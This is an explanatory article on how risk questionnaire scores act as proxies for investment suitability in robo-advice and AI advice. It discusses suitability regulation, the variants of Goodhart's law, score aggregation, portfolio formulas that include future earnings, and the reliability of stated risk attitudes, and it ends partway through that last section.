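# Risk questionnaires as proxies for suitability: how Goodhart's law affects AI financial advice and credit scoring

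## Suitability, risk questionnaires and Goodhart's law

A risk questionnaire is a short set of questions that a financial firm asks a client before recommending investments. For example, the client might choose from several possible reactions to a 20% fall in the market, or say how long the money can stay invested. The firm converts the answers into a risk score, which is a number or a band, and uses it to choose a portfolio, mainly by deciding how much to put into stocks. Human advisers have used these questionnaires for decades. Automated services called robo-advisers often have little other information about the client, and people now also ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the same kind of advice.

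The law in the United States and the European Union requires investment advice to fit the client's objectives, finances, knowledge and willingness to take risk. This requirement is called suitability, and matching a portfolio to a questionnaire score is not enough to meet it. The score is a proxy, which a firm measures and acts on, and suitability is the target it is meant to represent. Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics, holds that a measure becomes less informative about its target once someone optimises it or uses it for control. Lenders have a similar problem with credit scores, but they find out whether a score was right when the borrower repays or defaults, whereas no comparable event settles whether investment advice was suitable.

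### What suitability requires

In the United States the duty depends on who gives the advice. For brokers the older rule is *2111. Suitability*, usually cited as Rule 2111, from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. A broker must use reasonable diligence to learn the customer's "investment profile" and must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits that profile. The broker cannot disclaim this responsibility. The profile includes risk tolerance, time horizon and liquidity needs (how soon the customer may have to turn investments into cash). It also covers the customer's financial situation, tax position, age, goals, past experience of investing and existing holdings, along with anything else the customer discloses. Risk tolerance is thus one of nine named items, and the broker must obtain and analyse all nine unless there is a specific, documented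 reason to think one irrelevant.

FINRA divides the suitability duty into three parts. A recommendation must suit at least some investors, which requires the broker to understand the product. It must also suit the particular customer. Finally, a series of trades must not be excessive as a whole, even if each trade looks fine alone. A risk score is relevant to the second requirement but has very little to do with the other two.

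Rule 2111 was still in FINRA's rulebook in November 2026, unchanged since June 2020, but it no longer covers most household investors. It does not apply where Regulation Best Interest does, a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, adopted in 2019. That regulation covers a broker's recommendations to any "retail customer", meaning a natural person who uses the advice mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The customer profile in eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the federal government's online text as of 12 August 2026, has the same nine parts, but the standard is higher. The broker must act in the customer's best interest without placing the firm's own interest first, and has further duties on disclosure, conflicts of interest and compliance. The duty applies at the time of the recommendation, so a portfolio's later gains or losses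 do not determine whether recommending it was in the customer's best interest.

Most American robo-advisers are subject to the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, because they are typically registered investment advisers, which owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Act. The SEC's *IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care* explains that this duty runs through the whole relationship, while Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. The SEC staff had already considered what the duty means for automated services in guidance of February 2017, which Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reprints. An adviser must reasonably determine that its advice is suitable in light of the client's financial situation and objectives. The staff therefore suggest that a robo-adviser consider whether its questions gather enough information to support that conclusion,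 both for the first recommendation and for later advice. They also caution firms against implying that they offer a comprehensive financial plan if they ignore the client's taxes or debts. These are staff suggestions, and the binding duty comes from the Act.

The European rules come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains how to apply them in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023). A firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio must gather the necessary information on the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and investment objectives. ESMA lets a firm collect less information when the product or service is simple, but the advice must still meet the same standard.

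Several of ESMA's points apply directly to questionnaires. The firm decides what is suitable, and it should avoid giving clients the impression that they decide. It should not rely unduly on self-assessment, so it should ask what loss clients would accept over a given period rather than whether they feel comfortable with risk. It should look for contradictions, such as a client with little experience and an aggressive attitude to risk, and contact the client to resolve any that matter. Its tools must take account of everything relevant about each client, so tools that classify clients broadly "would not be fit for purpose". Read strictly, this casts doubt on many questionnaires that sort clients into five bands.

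The 2023 guidelines still applied in late 2026, but they may change. In March ESMA (2026) announced plans to make suitability assessments less complex. In its *Report CfE on retail investor journey* (2026), ESMA also undertook to consider updating its MiFID II guidelines where necessary. The EU institutions had reached a provisional agreement on a directive to strengthen the protection of retail investors, but the European Parliament rejected it in November 2026, according to EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), a bulletin from the Parliament's research service. The file is now with the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

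All of these rules concern advice, but some questionnaires are instead screening tests, used to decide whether a client may buy a risky product they have already picked. The EU's version is the appropriateness assessment, for which ESMA has separate guidelines, published as a final report in January 2022 and summarised in PwC Legal's *ESMA publishes final guidelines on appropriateness and execution-only requirements under MiFID II*. The assessment covers whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the product's risks, but not the client's finances or goals. After a bad result, the firm must at least warn the client, and it can choose to refuse the sale. Someone taking a screening test usually wants to pass and can often guess which answers will do it, whereas a client seeking advice has no obvious pass mark to aim at. Evidence that people game screening tests therefore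 does not automatically apply to questionnaires that shape advice.

### Risk tolerance and risk capacity

Risk tolerance is how much investment risk a client is willing to take. A client's reply to a question about risk tolerance is a stated risk answer. Risk capacity is how much loss the client can absorb, given facts like their income, debts, dependants and when they will need the money.

Two people of the same age might both say, perhaps sincerely, that they would sit out a 30% fall in the market. One has a secure job and a year's spending in the bank. The other is investing a house deposit due in eight months. A 30% fall would be unpleasant for the first person, but the second would lose the house because they could no longer pay the full deposit.

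The American texts have no single term for capacity. They cover it through the financial situation, time horizon and liquidity needs in the customer profile, and through a separate prohibition in FINRA's Rule 2111, which forbids a broker to recommend an investment without good grounds for thinking that the customer can afford it. ESMA more explicitly puts the "ability to bear losses" under the client's financial situation and risk tolerance under the client's objectives. It also lists circumstances that can change either, including a new child, a child about to start university, an insecure job, approaching retirement and a planned property purchase.

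In both systems, capacity for loss works as a limit. A firm has to satisfy itself that the client can bear the possible losses, however willing the client is to take risk. ESMA applies the same logic to joint clients. If a couple cannot agree on whose circumstances should count, the firm should use the weaker financial situation and the more conservative objectives. ESMA also thinks it unlikely that averaging the clients' knowledge and competence would comply with the duty to act in their best interests. A questionnaire that combines attitude and circumstances into one score can easily remove the limit, because a high score for willingness may offset a low one for savings.

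### From answers to portfolio

Usually, a client fills in a questionnaire, and the firm assigns points to each answer and combines them into a score. The score falls into one of a few bands, such as "conservative", "balanced" and "aggressive". Each band has a model portfolio, perhaps 60% stocks and 40% bonds for the middle one. The service buys the funds and rebalances them from time to time, and may rely on the same answers for years.

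A set of answers *a* gives a score *s = f(a)*, the score gives a band *b = g(s)*, and the band gives a portfolio *p = h(b)*. The first two steps lose information, because clients with quite different answers can get the same score and clients with different scores can share a band. Everyone in a band holds the same portfolio, so a one-point change in score can alter a client's stock share a good deal if it crosses a boundary, while a change of several points within a band has no effect. A fact that the form never asks about cannot affect *p*, however important it is to the client.

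In guidance reprinted by Morgan Lewis, the SEC staff wrote that some robo-advisers built a portfolio from only a client's age, income and financial goals, while others also asked about time horizon, risk tolerance or living expenses. Some forms gave clients no room to explain their answers, and a service might have no way for its staff to ask follow-up questions or resolve contradictory answers. The staff suggested that firms alert clients to inconsistent answers or flag them for review. They also found that many services let clients choose a portfolio other than the recommended one, so the score does not always determine the portfolio.

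Model portfolios are lawful in the EU. ESMA accepts that a firm may use common strategies for clients who share a profile, and may compare costs centrally for the whole group, provided it still makes sure that the investments suit each individual client. ESMA's risk profile covers knowledge, finances and objectives, which is more than most scores cover. Problems start when a firm treats a score based mainly on attitude questions as the whole profile.

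Fixed rules are the oldest way to automate the chain from answers to portfolio. Someone sets the points for each answer, the cut-offs for each band and the portfolio for each band, and the software applies them. Anyone with access to the table can see what a given answer does. ESMA expects firms to document the design of their algorithms, with decision trees or rules where relevant, to keep test plans and results, and to control changes. It also expects them to be able to suspend advice if they find an error that makes it unsuitable. A rule-based system uses the score to select a portfolio and does not try to change the score.

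A firm can instead train a model on past clients' details, each paired with an outcome, to predict the outcome for a new client. What the model learns depends on which outcome the firm chose. If it was the old risk score, the model learns to reproduce that proxy, including its omissions. If it was the portfolio that a human adviser picked, the model may reflect some good judgement about things the form never recorded, but it may also reflect the adviser's habits and sales incentives. No dataset records whether the advice was truly suitable. Firms also face a legal limit on using such models to fill gaps in a form, since ESMA tells them not to predict a client's experience from assumptions.

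A language-model adviser writes a recommendation from a plain-text description of the client. It can use facts that a standard form has no box for, such as a partner who is about to stop working. But it has no scoring table to inspect, so to learn how much weight one answer carries, a tester has to change that answer, keep the rest of the description the same, and compare the recommendations. ESMA defines robo-advice as advice or portfolio management through an automated or semi-automated client-facing system, which seems broad enough to include a language model that an investment firm offers to its clients. Someone who asks a general chatbot for the same advice may not be dealing with an investment firm.

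These designs can be mixed. For example, a language model could talk with the client and fill in the form, while a fixed table determines the portfolio. The client then has a richer conversation, but the portfolio still depends on a single score.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated the law in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975), a paper for a conference in Australia. British officials had found a seemingly stable statistical relation between the money supply, incomes and interest rates, and hoped to use it to steer the economy. In the early 1970s the relation broke down. Goodhart remarked, partly as a joke, that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The regularity had described how banks and borrowers behaved before anyone tried to steer the economy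 with it, and doing so gave them reasons to behave differently.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The word "target" can mislead, because Strathern uses it for the proxy, the number that people try to hit, while here it refers to what that number is supposed to measure.

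How much a measure degrades depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a person or system selects for high values of the proxy. A sales manager who pays a bonus for every client in the "aggressive" band exerts a lot of pressure on risk scores, while a researcher who only records them exerts none.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a proxy and its target can fail.

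Noise in the scores is enough to cause the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. A questionnaire score reflects partly the client's real risk tolerance and partly error, so selecting clients with high scores also favours those whose errors raised their scores. On average, clients in the top band will be somewhat less tolerant of risk than their scores suggest, because some of them got there by giving an uncharacteristically bold answer.

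In the extremal variant, a relation that holds over the ordinary range of a measure may fail at its far end, where different factors matter. For example, a firm might find that scores predict fairly well how clients with moderate-risk portfolios cope with a small loss. It might then put its few highest scorers into funds bought with borrowed money, where a fall could leave them unable to pay the rent.

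Causal failure occurs when a proxy and its target are correlated but the proxy does not cause the target, so changing the proxy does not change the target. For example, experienced investors with large savings may tend to give bold answers on a risk questionnaire, but an app that coaches a novice to give bolder answers does not increase the novice's savings.

In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, using a proxy gives people with their own aims a reason to manipulate it. For example, a salesperson who earns commission on risky funds might tell a client which boxes to tick on the risk questionnaire.

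These failures can occur together. The salesperson's coaching is adversarial in motive, but it is also a causal failure, because ticking different boxes doesn't change the client's ability to bear a loss. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Asking the questions twice reduces noise but does little against a salesperson who coaches the client both times.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

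Critics of risk questionnaires often invoke Goodhart's law for complaints that have little to do with it. Here, *S* is the score and *T* is the share of stocks that would suit the client. Nobody observes *T* directly.

One complaint is that the score is an imperfect proxy because *S* and *T* do not match well. The form may leave out the client's debts, or the client may have misread a question. This can happen on the first day a questionnaire is used, even if everyone answers honestly and nobody is optimising anything. The natural remedy is better questions.

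Another is over-reliance, in which the portfolio moves more with *S* than the best estimate of *T* would, given the score and everything else the adviser knows or could easily ask. The adviser gives the score too much weight, and a better measure of willingness to take risk would not fix that. Even if a questionnaire measured willingness without error, an adviser who set the stock share from it alone would still put the eight-month house deposit into stocks.

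The remaining claim, degradation, is that the relation between *S* and *T* weakens because someone is optimising *S*. Only this is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. It can affect a good questionnaire as readily as a poor one, and perhaps more so, since a score that firms trust is more worth manipulating. It also requires different evidence. If scores fit clients badly at a single point in time, the questionnaire may have degraded or may have been poor from the start. To tell which, an investigator needs to compare the same questionnaire before and after the pressure to optimise its score began, or compare places where that pressure is strong with places where it is weak.

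The regressional variant is a borderline case of Goodhart's law. When clients are sorted by a noisy score, the score overstates the risk tolerance of those at the top, even though it is as accurate across all clients as before. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as a Goodhart effect because selection produces the gap between score and tolerance. For a robo-adviser that only assigns each client to a band, it is probably more useful to treat the gap as measurement error, and to speak of Goodhart's law once someone seeks out high scores, for example by marketing a leveraged fund only to the highest-scoring clients.

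A fixed-rule robo-adviser can therefore serve a client badly for years without any Goodhart effect. It may use a form that never asks about debts and then follow the resulting score exactly. In that case it relies too heavily on an imperfect proxy, but the proxy has not got worse. If the firm then began paying staff for each client who landed in the "aggressive" band, and the people in that band turned out to be more cautious or more indebted than those who had reached it before, the score itself would have become a worse proxy.

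## What a single risk score leaves out

Many firms compute the risk score by adding up the points for each answer. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading Chinese robo-adviser that asks new clients 11 questions about investment experience, risk tolerance and related topics. The adviser uses the total to place each client in one of five categories, and existing clients typically retake the questionnaire every two years. Adding is easy to program and check, but it discards most of the information in the client's answers.

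### Adding up the answers

Suppose a questionnaire has two questions on risk tolerance (willingness to take risk) and three on risk capacity (ability to absorb a loss), each scored from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest. The capacity questions cover when the client needs the money, how much cash they have in reserve and how secure their income is. Client A scores 5 and 5 on tolerance, then 1, 2 and 2 on capacity. Client B scores 2 and 2 on tolerance, then 4, 4 and 3 on capacity. Both total 15, the midpoint of the possible range of 5 to 25, so both get the same medium-risk portfolio.

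One portfolio is unlikely to suit both A and B. A is happy to take risks but needs the money soon and has little to fall back on. B dislikes losses but could withstand one without selling anything.

The five answers can combine in 3,125 ways but produce only 21 different totals, and 381 of the combinations add up to 15. Adding the answers also lets a strength in one area cancel a weakness in another, point for point. Someone with the highest-scoring answers on tolerance and the lowest-scoring answers on capacity gets 13, just below the middle. If the firm replaced one capacity question with a third tolerance question, the same person would get 17. The number of questions on a subject therefore acts as a weight, whether or not the firm intended it.

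In CSA and CIRO's *Client Focused Reforms* (2025), the staff of Canada's securities regulators tell firms to assess risk tolerance and capacity separately and set the client's overall risk profile at the lower of the two, or document why they did otherwise. The guidance followed a review of 105 firms of many kinds, not just robo-advisers. Some firms relied on tolerance alone, and some used forms that merged it with capacity and so produced inaccurate profiles. One form had an answer for clients who were both prepared for high risk and able to withstand losses, but none for clients who were only prepared for it. Firms can also lose information before they add up a score. Some recorded a client's financial assets in ranges as wide as $1 million to $5 million, so a $400,000 investment could have been anywhere from 8% to 40% of the total.

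*How do you determine the portfolio that offers the maximum expected return*, from the American robo-adviser Wealthfront, describes a compromise between adding the scores for willingness and capacity and taking the lower of the two. Wealthfront combines both scores but gives more weight to the more cautious one. It also lowers clients' scores if their answers about willingness are inconsistent. The table compares the three approaches for clients A and B, with an illustrative weight of three-quarters on the lower score.

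| | Tolerance (average) | Capacity (average) | Average of all five answers | Lower of the two | Three-quarters weight on the lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 5.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Client B | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The lower-of rule moves both clients to a cautious portfolio and barely distinguishes between them, but it ensures that neither takes more risk than their weaker score supports. The firm can also see which score set the limit. A's limit should rise if A builds up savings, whereas more savings would not change B's.

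Using the lower score protects clients, but it ignores the higher one, so a client with a tolerance of 2 gets the same portfolio whether their capacity is 2 or 5. It also turns random error into a bias towards caution. Suppose a client's true scores are both 3, but each measurement independently comes out as 2 or 4 with equal probability. The mean of the two measurements would be 3 on average, but the lower one is 2 three times out of four and 4 otherwise, so it averages 2.5. Across many clients, this leads to less money in stocks, and lower expected returns, than using either measurement alone.

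Some firms avoid part of the problem by keeping separate scores. The brokerage Charles Schwab, for example, has a questionnaire with two questions on time horizon and five on self-assessed risk tolerance, and it scores the two topics separately (*Investor risk profiles of large language models*, 2026). The paper used this questionnaire partly because very few firms publish their exact scoring method. Keeping the horizon separate would help client A, but none of the seven questions covers debts or income.

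### The standard portfolio formula

Economists have a formula for how much of a person's wealth should be in stocks, which the economist Robert Merton published in 1969:

*share in stocks = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)*

The expected excess return is how much more stocks are expected to earn than a safe asset. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely stock returns vary. Risk aversion measures how strongly the person dislikes risk. According to the investment firm Elm Wealth (2026), someone with a risk aversion of 2.5 would be indifferent to a coin toss that either raised their wealth by 40% or cut it by 20%. For someone with a risk aversion of 5, the equivalent gamble is roughly a 20% gain or a 10% loss.

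If stocks are expected to earn 4% a year more than the safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04), a person with a risk aversion of 5 should hold 0.04 / (5 × 0.04), or 20%, in stocks. Halving risk aversion to 2.5 doubles the share to 40%.

Risk aversion is the only one of the formula's three inputs that depends on the client. Elm Wealth notes that the formula is exact only under major assumptions, including that the investor has no earned income and no minimum level of spending. Most clients have earned income, a minimum level of spending, or both, so an adviser needs to know their risk capacity as well as their risk tolerance.

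### Future earnings

Consider two clients who each have 100,000 in savings and want 20% of their total wealth in stocks. One is retired and, for simplicity, has no other income. The retiree's total wealth is 100,000, so 20,000 should go into stocks, or 20% of savings. The other is a worker whose future earnings are completely safe and worth 300,000 today. The worker's total wealth is 400,000, so 80,000 should go into stocks. The worker can't invest earnings that haven't arrived, so the full 80,000 has to come from savings, which puts 80% of savings in stocks.

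The two clients are taking the same risk relative to their total wealth, even though the worker's portfolio looks four times as risky. If stocks fall 30%, the worker loses 24,000 and the retiree loses 6,000, which is 6% of each client's wealth. A questionnaire that measured risk tolerance perfectly would give both clients the same score.

With *H* for the present value of future earnings and *W* for savings, the general rule is:

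*share of savings in stocks = base share × (1 + H/W)*

The base share is the standard formula's result, 20% in this example. An adviser caps the recommended stock share at 100% if the client can't borrow to invest. Choi, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Practical Finance*, adapted this rule to uncertain earnings. They solved a detailed model of lifetime saving and investing for 5,103 combinations of assumptions, then worked out how heavily to discount future earnings for the simple rule to match the model's answers. The adapted rule's recommendations were typically within about four percentage points of the best stock share.

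Munk (2020), in *A Mean-Variance Benchmark for Household Portfolios over the Life Cycle*, puts the ratio of earnings to savings at 55 for the median American worker aged 25. At that ratio, even someone who wanted only 2% of total wealth in stocks would have to put all their savings into them. The recommended share falls as savings grow. Investment Officer's *Investors underestimate risk capacity, Yale finds* applies Choi's formula to a couple who should hold well over 76% of their portfolio in stocks, but only 53% once they have $800,000 invested.

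This changes if earnings tend to fall when markets fall. A brokerage employee may lose a bonus, or the job, in the same months that stocks collapse. For such people, Choi and colleagues subtract *β × H/W* from the stock share, where *β* (beta) is roughly the percentage by which lasting earnings move when stocks move by 1%. With a beta of 0.2, the worker's 300,000 of future earnings carries as much market risk as 60,000 in stocks. The worker wanted 80,000 in total, so only 20,000 of savings should go into stocks, which is 20%, the same share as for the retiree. With a beta of 0.3, the earnings alone carry more market risk than the worker wants, so the right amount of stocks is zero.

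For a typical household, beta seems to be close to zero. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate that the average American household's earnings growth had a correlation of 0.007 with stock returns between 1980 and 2020. But Munk cites estimates of the correlation for groups of different sex, age and education that range from -0.25 to 0.3. With the volatilities that Choi and colleagues use for college graduates' earnings and for stocks, a beta of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, near the top of that range. Treating earnings as bond-like is therefore probably reasonable for most people but would be a serious mistake for some, and a questionnaire needs at least a question about occupation to identify them.

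Lifetime earnings are also an incomplete measure of capacity, because earnings over the next 30 years can't pay a house deposit due in eight months. The formula measures a client's long-run resources, while much of what regulators mean by capacity concerns near-term bills. A careful adviser has to consider both, perhaps by setting aside money for known bills before applying the formula to the rest.

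The example also gives a second way to estimate the cost of the lower-of rule. If the worker's tolerance score leads to the 20% portfolio, the rule prevents higher capacity from raising that share, so the worker holds 20,000 in stocks instead of 80,000. At an excess return of 4%, this costs 2,400 a year in expected returns. Some of that return is only compensation for risk. Munk uses a measure of well-being that subtracts a penalty for variance from the expected return on total wealth. By that measure, the worker is about 900 a year worse off.

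### What robo-advisers ask and use

Tertilt and Scholz used software to fill in the questionnaires of 13 robo-advisers repeatedly, changing the answers to see which ones affected the portfolio. Seven of the services were in Germany, three in the United States and three in the United Kingdom. *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Ross, 2019), a digest of their paper, dates the data to April to June 2016. *An Evaluation of Robo-Advisor Risk Assessment Questionnaires in Selected Asia Pacific Economies* (Lai and Chow, 2023) reports that the services asked ten questions on average, but only about 60% of the questions affected the risk assessment or the recommendation. A firm may have legal or commercial reasons to ask a question that does not affect the portfolio, but a client who answers it would reasonably expect the answer to count.

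In the largest of these studies, *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor*, Scherer and Lehner (2022) collected about 243,000 recommendations from 16 services in June 2021. They estimate that these services managed roughly three-quarters of the money in the German robo-advice market. All 16 asked how much the client wanted to invest, 15 asked about time horizon and 13 about monthly income. None collected enough information to work out the client's household balance sheet or the value of their future earnings.

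Scherer and Lehner measured how much each answer influenced the recommended stock share. A question about attitude to risk was the most influential input at 12 of the 16 services. At three of them (Whitebox, Ginmon and Solidvest) it explained all the variation, even though Ginmon and Solidvest each had eight inputs. Investment experience was the most influential input at another three services, and the client's goal at one. Answers about wealth and income had little influence at any service.

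At Scalable Capital, the largest service in the sample, the stock share rose by about 56 percentage points from the lowest to the highest answer on acceptable fluctuations, but by only about 0.9 points from the lowest to the highest income.

To test the services' rules, the software tried every combination of answers once, including combinations that few real people would give, so these figures don't show how many clients received a poor recommendation. Ignoring wealth is also not always wrong. Under the standard formula, if a client has no other resources, doubling their savings doesn't change the percentage they should hold in stocks. Leaving out the size and safety of future earnings relative to savings is more serious, and estimating these requires the client's age and some idea of their job as well as their income.

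In an earlier study, *What Drives Robo-Advice?*, Scherer and Lehner tested one of the largest American robo-advisers with 151,200 types of investor. The client's goal and time horizon, rather than their attitude to risk, had the most influence on its advice. Future earnings and other household risks again played no role. Wealthfront is a partial exception, since it uses a client's age and current income to project their income growth and saving, then estimates whether they will have enough to live on in retirement.

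Lai and Chow looked at 30 services in seven Asia-Pacific economies in 2022 and counted 142 questions on risk tolerance and 66 on risk capacity. A service that added up a typical mix of these answers would therefore give tolerance about twice the weight of capacity. This count is more informative than their other main result, that most answers had no significant correlation with the recommended stock share. They calculated the correlations separately for each economy, with one service in India, two each in Hong Kong and South Korea, and no more than seven anywhere. With so few services, a question could easily have a large effect on the recommendation without showing a significant correlation. Their invented investors also differed in both family situation and attitude to risk, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

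Newer evidence is less systematic, but it doesn't suggest that the basic design has changed. *Agentic AI* (2026) still describes using a questionnaire to choose a model portfolio as standard. It also cites 2024 research that found the steps between answers and portfolio weights opaque, and the differences between providers larger than portfolio theory could explain. The Chinese robo-adviser was still adding up its 11 answers in 2025. Language-model advisers can use a much fuller description of the client, but they may still neglect capacity.

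### Equal weights or a simple score

Financial Planning's *Has the risk score gained too much power?* reports on a white paper from Nebo Wealth, which sells portfolio design software and so has a commercial interest. Nebo wants advisers to rely less on the risk score and give equal weight to risk tolerance, time horizon and the return the client needs to meet their goals. The paper describes two investors who both score 60 and would get 60% stocks. One is 30, earns $75,000 and has saved $40,000. The other is 60, earns $160,000 and has saved $800,000.

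The earnings formula supports Nebo's complaint. If both investors wanted 20% of their total wealth, including future pay, in stocks, the younger one would put all their savings into stocks, even after heavily discounting nearly four decades of pay. The older one has perhaps seven years of pay left, worth at most 1.4 times their savings. Ignoring pensions, the formula would put no more than 48% of their savings into stocks.

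Equal weights are a poor remedy, though, because a high value on one factor can still offset a low value on another. The return a client needs is especially awkward to include. People who have saved too little need high returns, so giving this factor equal weight would push them into riskier portfolios just when they can least afford a loss. Wealthfront instead lowers a client's risk score if their projected retirement income falls short of their likely spending, because it concludes that they can't afford much risk.

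The case for a simple score rests partly on trust. Scherer and Lehner give the example of a young government employee who has 90% of their wealth in future earnings that are as safe as government bonds. Even if this person is very risk-averse, in theory the best choice might be to put all their savings into stocks, because stocks would still be only 10% of their total wealth. Scherer and Lehner doubt that this reasoning would make sense to the client or persuade a court after large losses. They think robo-advisers keep their advice simple for commercial reasons, not because they are unaware of the theory. In a 2025 survey that appears in Morningstar's *Measuring Client Risk Tolerance*, human advisers also wanted risk tools that are easy to understand and useful in conversations with clients.

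Fuller models are also sensitive to which factors they include. Adding housing to the model leads Munk to conclude that some young households should hold no stocks, because a house with a mortgage is a better investment for them. Two respectable models could therefore give the same household opposite advice. The assumptions in a simple rule are at least easy to find and argue about.

Choi and colleagues estimate that holding 60% in stocks for life costs a 22-year-old the equivalent of 3.75% of lifetime consumption on average, compared with the best possible strategy in their model. The old rule of thumb that your stock share should be 100 minus your age costs 2%, and their own formula costs 0.06%. These estimates depend on the model, which leaves out housing, but they suggest that using the client's age, which is easy to check, can recover nearly half of the loss from a fixed portfolio.

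That is a good argument for simplicity, but not for a single total. A firm can show a client separate scores for willingness and capacity, and explain which one is holding down the share in stocks. It can also set a few fixed limits, such as keeping money out of stocks if the client will need it within a year. Client A would understand that limit immediately, and the firm needs only one question to apply it.

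## Measurement error and how closely a portfolio should follow the score

A firm can score willingness and capacity separately and still misjudge a client, because people don't answer questions about risk the same way every time. Clients can look up the answers to many capacity questions, such as a date or a bank balance, but they have to judge their own willingness to take risk, and their rating may depend on their mood or that morning's news. The more closely a portfolio follows that rating, the more this error affects it.

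### Attitude plus error

Classical test theory, a standard approach in psychology, treats an answer *x* as the sum of the person's attitude *t* and a random error *e*:

*x = t + e*

The attitude is the average answer that the person would give if they could answer many times, each time afresh. Reliability, written *ρ* (rho), is the share of the variance in people's answers that comes from differences in attitude:

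*ρ = var(t) / var(x)*

Researchers can't observe attitudes, but they can estimate a questionnaire's reliability by giving it to the same people twice. If attitudes haven't changed and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the two sets of answers have only attitude in common, so the correlation between them equals the reliability. Grable (2017), in *Financial Risk Tolerance*, recommends that advisers use questionnaires with a reliability of at least 0.70, and cites US Department of Labor guidelines that class anything lower as questionable.

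A reliable question can still measure the wrong thing. A client who misreads it the same way each time will give consistent answers, and the score will then reflect the misreading as if it were the client's attitude to risk. Grable warns that some forms meant to measure risk tolerance measure something else, such as the client's time horizon or spending preferences.

### Two retests

The larger of two useful retests comes from the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which the US Federal Reserve asks households about their money. The survey normally takes a new sample every three years, but in 2009 the Fed went back to the households from 2007. It reached almost 89% of those eligible, as Bricker, Bucks and colleagues report in *Surveying the Aftermath of the Storm* (2011). Both interviews asked how much financial risk people were willing to take, with four answers ranging from substantial risk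 to none.

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) compared answers from 2007 and 2009 for 3,712 households in which the same person replied both times. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47. About 41% of households changed their answer, and 7.5% moved by two or more levels. The 59% repeat rate may overstate how reliable the question is. It had only four options, and about four in ten households chose the most cautious one in 2007, so many people would have matched their earlier answer by chance.

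The other retest covers a shorter and calmer period. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, and retested 109 of them six months later. In one question, people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10. Bakshi and colleagues put the retest correlation for this rating at 0.54. About one person in three changed their rating by at least two points, and about one in six by at least three. Adding a retest from Basel brought the sample to 171 people and the correlation to 0.57.

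The Basel-Berlin participants were young, which probably lowered the correlation. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 358 risk measures and 579,114 respondents in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* and found that stated attitudes are most stable in middle age. Among households in the American panel with at least $5,000 in financial assets, 53% of those under 40 changed their answer, compared with 34% of those aged 60 and over. A firm that applied one reliability figure to clients of all ages would probably trust younger clients' answers too much and older clients' too little.

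### How much of the change was real

The two rounds of American interviews took place before and after the 2008 financial crisis. US share prices fell 39% in 2008, and the second round ran from July 2009 to January 2010. Some households had good reasons to change their answers, and to that extent the correlation of 0.47 understates the question's reliability.

The answers show signs of a real shift towards caution. Weighted by group size, Bricker and colleagues' figures show that the share of families unwilling to take any financial risk rose from about 41% to 46%. The increase was 12 percentage points among families that had fallen furthest in the wealth rankings, and there was no increase among those that had risen furthest. Random error wouldn't produce that pattern. *Do Market Returns Influence Risk Tolerance?* (Yao and Curl, 2011) also found that stated risk tolerance tended to rise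 and fall with the stock market in an American panel from 1992 to 2006.

However, 41% of households changed their answer, and the net shift was only about five points. Most of the changes cancelled out, as random errors would. Real changes could also have cancelled out, since more than a third of families didn't lose wealth over the two years.

Bakshi and colleagues estimate that 60% to 80% of the variance in the changes was noise. They calculate that, with a correlation of 0.47 between two answers, the change between them has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.47) = 1.06 times that of a single answer. If the question's reliability over a short period is 0.57, error contributes 2 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.86, or about 80% of the total. If it is 0.68, the average for stated attitudes in Frey and colleagues' retest, error contributes 0.64, or 60%. A reliability of 0.68 is probably too high for a single question,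 because that average includes scales made up of many questions. Bagaïni and colleagues used a model that separates random error from real change, and got an average reliability of 0.61 for stated attitudes, which would make noise about 74% of the total.

Risk attitudes change, but less than people's answers do. In *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?*, Sahm (2007) analysed the answers that 12,000 Americans gave between 1992 and 2002 to questions about hypothetical gambles over their lifetime income. Risk tolerance changed with age and the economy, but lasting differences between people accounted for 73% of the systematic variation.

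### How far to discount an answer

An adviser usually knows a client's age, education, income and wealth, and these partly predict the answer. In the American panel they predicted 21% of the variance, a share that statisticians call *R²*. Bakshi and colleagues combine the answer and the facts as follows:

*estimated attitude = m + λ(x − m)*, where *λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)*

Here *m* is the answer the facts predict, and the weight *λ* (lambda) is how far the adviser should move from that prediction towards the client's actual answer.

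To see where the weight comes from, suppose the variance in people's answers is 100 units. With a reliability of 0.47, 47 units come from attitude and 53 from error. Facts such as age and income predict 21 units. If errors are random, these facts can't predict them, so all 21 units must come from attitude. The remaining 79 units consist of 26 from attitude and 53 from error. On average, 26/79, or 33%, of the gap between a client's answer and the prediction reflects the client's attitude.

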